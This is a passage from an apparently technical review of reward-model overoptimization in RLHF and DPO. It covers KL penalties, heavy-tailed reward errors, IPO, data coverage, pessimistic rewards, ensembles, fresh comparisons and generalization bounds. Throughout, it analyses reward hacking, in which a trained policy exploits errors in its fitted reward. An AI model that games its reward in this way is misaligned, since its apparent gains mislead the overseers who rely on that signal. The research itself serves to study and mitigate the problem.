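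Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Likewise, in the running example, changing β only moves the policy along one fixed curve. The penalty prevents the decline if β happens to put the policy near the peak, but finding the peak requires knowing the true reward.

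Later work found the same pattern of overoptimization in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting the objective for length did not help and may have made overoptimization worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the decline in quality can begin before training completes one pass over the data.

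### How far a given amount of data allows one to optimize

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards, and there are M comparisons. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the gain in average true reward is at most

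s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same square-root law that the soft-optimal policy follows when rewards are normally distributed. The limit from M comes from the number of responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws is only about s√(2 log m) above the average.

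Adding comparisons therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 41% if p is near 1. Increasing the divergence much beyond log(pM) cannot add anything.

The extra divergence is also harmless in this model. To show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use the average true reward given the data as the fitted reward. A policy's expected fitted reward then equals its expected true reward, so increasing the first never lowers the second. A response that nobody compared, like D, would get the population average rather than a 5. A neural network fitted by maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee this equality, so the theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse.

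The team tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and three fitted models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each fitted model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. The peak clearly grows slowly with M, but this model's results barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger models. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

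Nika and colleagues derive a related rule for β. Their bound on how far DPO falls short of the best possible policy contains a loss due to the KL penalty and an estimation error. The loss is β times the best policy's KL divergence from the reference. The estimation error is proportional to d/(βn), where d is the number of policy features and n is the number of comparisons. Lowering β reduces the first term and increases the second. The two balance when β is proportional to √(d/n), so a hundred times as much data would justify a β ten times smaller.

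### Heavy-tailed errors

For some reward errors, no value of β is large enough to keep the policy from exploiting them. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

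The construction makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Take responses with rewards above a threshold t, and raise their total probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table shows the divergence it requires when the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, and with probability e^{−t}, which is not:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
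|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the learned reward r̂ has a heavy tail under the reference policy, the KL penalty approaches zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme responses. The normalizer Z(x), which averages exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy, is then infinite for every β, so no soft-optimal policy exists.

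If the extreme values of the fitted reward come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average true reward as the reference, even though its fitted reward can be very large.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. If the true reward and the error are both normal, with standard deviations s and u, the soft-optimal policy raises the average true reward by s²/β and the average error by u²/β, so a fraction s²/(s² + u²) of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues derive the same split and point out that it cannot explain their results, because the true reward would never fall. The decline they measured requires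 a different kind of error, such as one concentrated on bad responses, as with D.

A language model has finitely many possible responses up to a maximum length, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but they could still behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Rewards for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for the larger model. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 from Llama and gain about 0.02 in reward.

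These tests suggest that current reward errors are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true reward. They conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite imperfect rewards. Even if the errors were heavy-tailed, the disastrous policies would be only one family of high-scoring solutions, and training might not find them. A bounded reward function would rule out these policies.

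### Comparisons that one side always wins

A fitted reward can also grow without bound even when the true reward is modest. If C had won every comparison, no finite reward for C would maximize the likelihood. The KL penalty cannot offset this, because it never exceeds 2.30β in the three-response example. At β = 5, a strong penalty, the policy chooses C 44% of the time when C's fitted reward is 10 and 99.96% of the time when it is 50. If both stages ran to completion, the policy would always choose C, whatever the value of β.

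If each response had its own freely fitted reward, maximum likelihood would push the reward gap between two responses to infinity after a single vote, just as it would after a thousand unanimous votes. Lambert notes that most reward models are trained with no regularization beyond the comparison loss. Only shared parameters and early stopping then keep the rewards finite.

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023 to avoid this kind of overfitting. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that IPO maximizes the policy's chance of beating a response from a fixed distribution μ, minus a KL penalty. This is stage 2 with the reward replaced by p(y), the average probability that y beats a sample from μ. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/β). Since p(y) lies between 0 and 1, the preferences can change the odds between two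 responses, relative to π_ref, by a factor of at most exp(1/β), even if one always wins.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for one comparison. With h for the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, it is

(h − 1/2)².

When the first response wins a comparison, DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss is smallest at h = 1/2. When the second response wins, IPO's loss is smallest at h = −1/2. If the first response wins a fraction q of the comparisons between the two, IPO's average loss is therefore smallest at h = q − 1/2. In a synthetic experiment that the survey describes, DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

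The bound makes strong preferences harder to tell apart. Win rates of 90% and 99% give implicit reward differences of 0.40 and 0.49 under IPO, compared with 2.2 and 4.6 under Bradley–Terry. The IPO policy also changes with the opponent distribution μ. A small β removes much of the bound's protection, since exp(1/β) is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 but nearly 500 million at β = 0.05.

### Responses missing from the data

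DPO and stage 2 treat D differently because it appears in no comparisons. The DPO loss depends only on the odds among A, B and C. Suppose a policy gives D probability t and divides the rest among A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:6. At β = 0.5, it fits the comparisons equally well whether t is 0.001 or 0.8. The loss compares the policy with π_ref only on responses in the dataset, so π_ref does not constrain t.

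Stage 2 computes its penalty on responses sampled from the policy, so if D becomes common, each sampled D incurs a penalty of β log(t/0.001). The penalty also limits the total divergence to KL(π̂, π_ref) ≤ R/β if fitted rewards span a range of at most R, because Stage 2 never returns a policy with a lower objective than the reference's. This limit can be too loose to prevent overoptimization, as the policy with 80% D shows. But if the reference probability of D were 10⁻²⁰, a fitted reward of 5 would raise it only to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the DPO loss would still permit t = 0.8.

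*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the reference policy assigns two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero. In the data's only comparison, the first response beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes it. Stage 2 can return only (1, 0, 0). Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can produce are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

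That conclusion depends on the reference policy giving the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were positive and the reward model could give the response any reward, the equivalence theorem implies that both methods would have the same set of solutions. In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO and the learned reward model overvalued some unseen responses. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty in PPO kept such responses rare.

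*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the true reward is bounded, and examines how much of the response space the data must cover. It assumes that the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy. Global coverage requires that no policy produce any response more than C times as often as the reference does. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The paper proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while two-stage RLHF needs only local coverage.

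Global coverage is a very strict condition because it must hold even for a policy that always gives the reference's least likely response. C therefore has to be at least the inverse of that response's probability under the reference. There are roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹³, and C would be at least about 10¹¹³.

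Local coverage can also fail badly. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a KL divergence of ε from the reference policy can make a response more likely by a factor of about exp(ε/p), where p is the response's final probability. For example, a policy can make a response 22,000 times as likely, raising its probability to 1%, with a divergence of only 0.09. The mechanism is the same as with heavy tails, so a small divergence alone does not guarantee that the reward model is reliable on the policy's output.

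DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, which moves probability to text outside the dataset. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable when the data contain only mediocre responses and the model's features extrapolate correctly, because the probability can move to better responses. If the features do not extrapolate correctly, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses.

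The hybrid method HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the human comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabeled samples from the current policy. On summarization, it had a higher win rate than DPO and diverged less from the reference policy. The penalty can limit this divergence, but it provides no information about which unseen responses are good.

### Pessimistic rewards

Pessimism judges a policy by the least favourable reward that the comparisons still allow. In its general form, it chooses

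π̂ = argmax_π min_{r∈S} J_r(π),

where J_r is the stage 2 objective with reward r, and S contains every reward whose comparison loss is within some δ of the minimum. No comparison involves D, so S includes rewards that rank D very low, and a policy that often answers D does badly under them.

Good responses also lose some of their advantage. A simpler version uses the lower end of the 95% interval for each response's lead over A. At β = 0.5, this would reduce C's share in the three-response example from 67% to 55%, even though C's estimated reward is exactly right.

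The minimum is hard to compute for neural networks. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyze a pessimistic method of this kind but describe it as computationally impractical in general. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid constructing S. They add a term to the stage 1 loss that penalizes a reward for promising too much:

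r̂ = argmin_r [L(r) + α max_π J_r(π)].

They prove that the policy for this reward also solves a max–min problem like the one above, whose δ depends on α and the policy.

The method simplifies if each reward averages zero under the reference. The maximum of J_r is β log Z(x), and averaging the implicit-reward formula over the reference shows that this equals β KL(π_ref, π). Minimizing the new loss is therefore the same as minimizing

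L_DPO(π) + αβ KL(π_ref, π).

In the example, the first term does not depend on t, the probability of D. If A, B and C keep their proportions, the second term is smallest when t is 0.001, D's reference probability. D therefore returns to that probability for any positive α, and a response without evidence gets neither a bonus nor a penalty. If the calibration uses the preferred responses instead of the reference, the second term becomes supervised fine-tuning on those responses, which is similar to a modification of DPO that Lambert also describes.

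Mei and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, if rewards are linear and the data have sufficient coverage. The constants grow exponentially with the maximum allowed size of the reward weights, so the theorem can't be used to estimate the actual error. On a set of science questions, their method outperformed DPO and IPO with three language models and avoided overoptimization.

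Nika and colleagues point out that existing guarantees for pessimism under poor coverage apply to reward maximization without a KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF and DPO remain vulnerable to poor coverage despite their KL penalty, so the penalty does not replace pessimism.

An ensemble is an approximation that takes less computation. It
 consists of several reward models, and the policy is trained on their lowest score, or on their average score minus a multiple of the spread. If the models score D differently, its combined score falls. If they share a bias, for instance because they start from the same network and train on the same comparisons, their agreement is misleading. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles. The one by Eisenstein and colleagues states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026)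 lists further approaches, including merging models and separating out the parts of a reward that policies tend to exploit.

### New comparisons on the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy is to ask raters about the responses that the policy has started to produce. At β = 0.5, the policy with the inflated reward produces D so often that about 32 of every 100 independently drawn pairs contain D and another response. Under the true rewards, D would win only about seven of those 32 comparisons, so refitting the reward on them would quickly correct the error. Getting as many comparisons with D from the reference policy would take about 16,000 pairs.

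Underestimated rewards are harder to correct. If the reward model had underrated C by 5, the policy would almost never answer C, and new comparisons would seldom include it. Mei and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of their extra term when they can collect new labels, so that the fit favours rewards under which a high value is possible. The new comparisons then show whether C is good, and the policy keeps it if it is.

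For linear rewards, the total shortfall over T rounds provably grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows. The constant in this bound contains exp(2c + c/β), where c limits the size of the weights. At c = 1 and β = 0.05 this factor is about 4 × 10⁹, so the guarantee is of little numerical use for typical settings.

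*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round brings smaller gains.

### Generalization bounds from 2026

Two papers from early 2026 bound the difference between a policy's measured performance in training and its performance on new prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true rewards are linear and available during training, so its analysis has no term for reward-model error. If the features of n training prompts cover the feature space as n grows, the error of a policy trained to the exact optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient training for T steps adds an error of order T^(−1/8), so halving that part of the bound takes 256 times as many steps.

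Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do include it. They consider a fixed policy π evaluated on n prompts with m sampled responses each, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Developers often clip each log ratio log(π/π_ref) to the range from −τ to τ, because a few extreme values can make the KL estimate very noisy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured objective differs from the true one by at most the sum of three terms:

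| Source of error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm))] |
| Reward shift | C(π) · √L |
| KL clipping | β times the average amount by which the log ratio's size exceeds τ |

L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. The coverage coefficient C(π) is the root mean square of the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the training distribution's.

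Only the sampling term shrinks with more evaluation data. With β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.14 for 1,000 prompts with four responses each and 0.09 for 4,000 prompts with one response each. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts therefore tighten the bound more than extra responses per prompt do. If reading a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best. The bound is weaker when developers use the evaluation data to choose the policy. Choosing among 100 checkpoints makes the sampling term about 1.5 times as large.

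A smaller threshold τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective. The bound is minimized by clipping about 9% of responses for 4,000 prompts with one response each, and a smaller share as the evaluation grows. Clipping can worsen overoptimization because it weakens the penalty on the responses that most need restraint. At β = 0.5, D's log ratio is about 6.7, so with τ = 5 the penalty on each D would stop increasing before D became that common.

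The reward-shift term describes how errors are amplified, and it is almost exact in the four-response example. The reward model is wrong by 5 on a response with reference probability 0.001, so √L = √(0.001 × 25) ≈ 0.16. At β = 1, the coverage coefficient is 2.7, the bound on the error in average reward is 0.43, and the actual error is 0.38. At β = 0.5, the coefficient is 25, and both the bound and the actual error are 4.02. Halving β therefore makes the error in average reward about ten times larger, even though the reward model and its error on the training distribution are unchanged.

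Developers can reduce this term by improving the reward model or by collecting comparisons closer to the policy's output, which lowers C(π). Tang and colleagues do not derive how many comparisons to collect. They note that developers usually cannot observe L from preference labels, because it measures the distance to the true reward. The term that matters most for overoptimization is therefore the hardest to estimate for a real language model.
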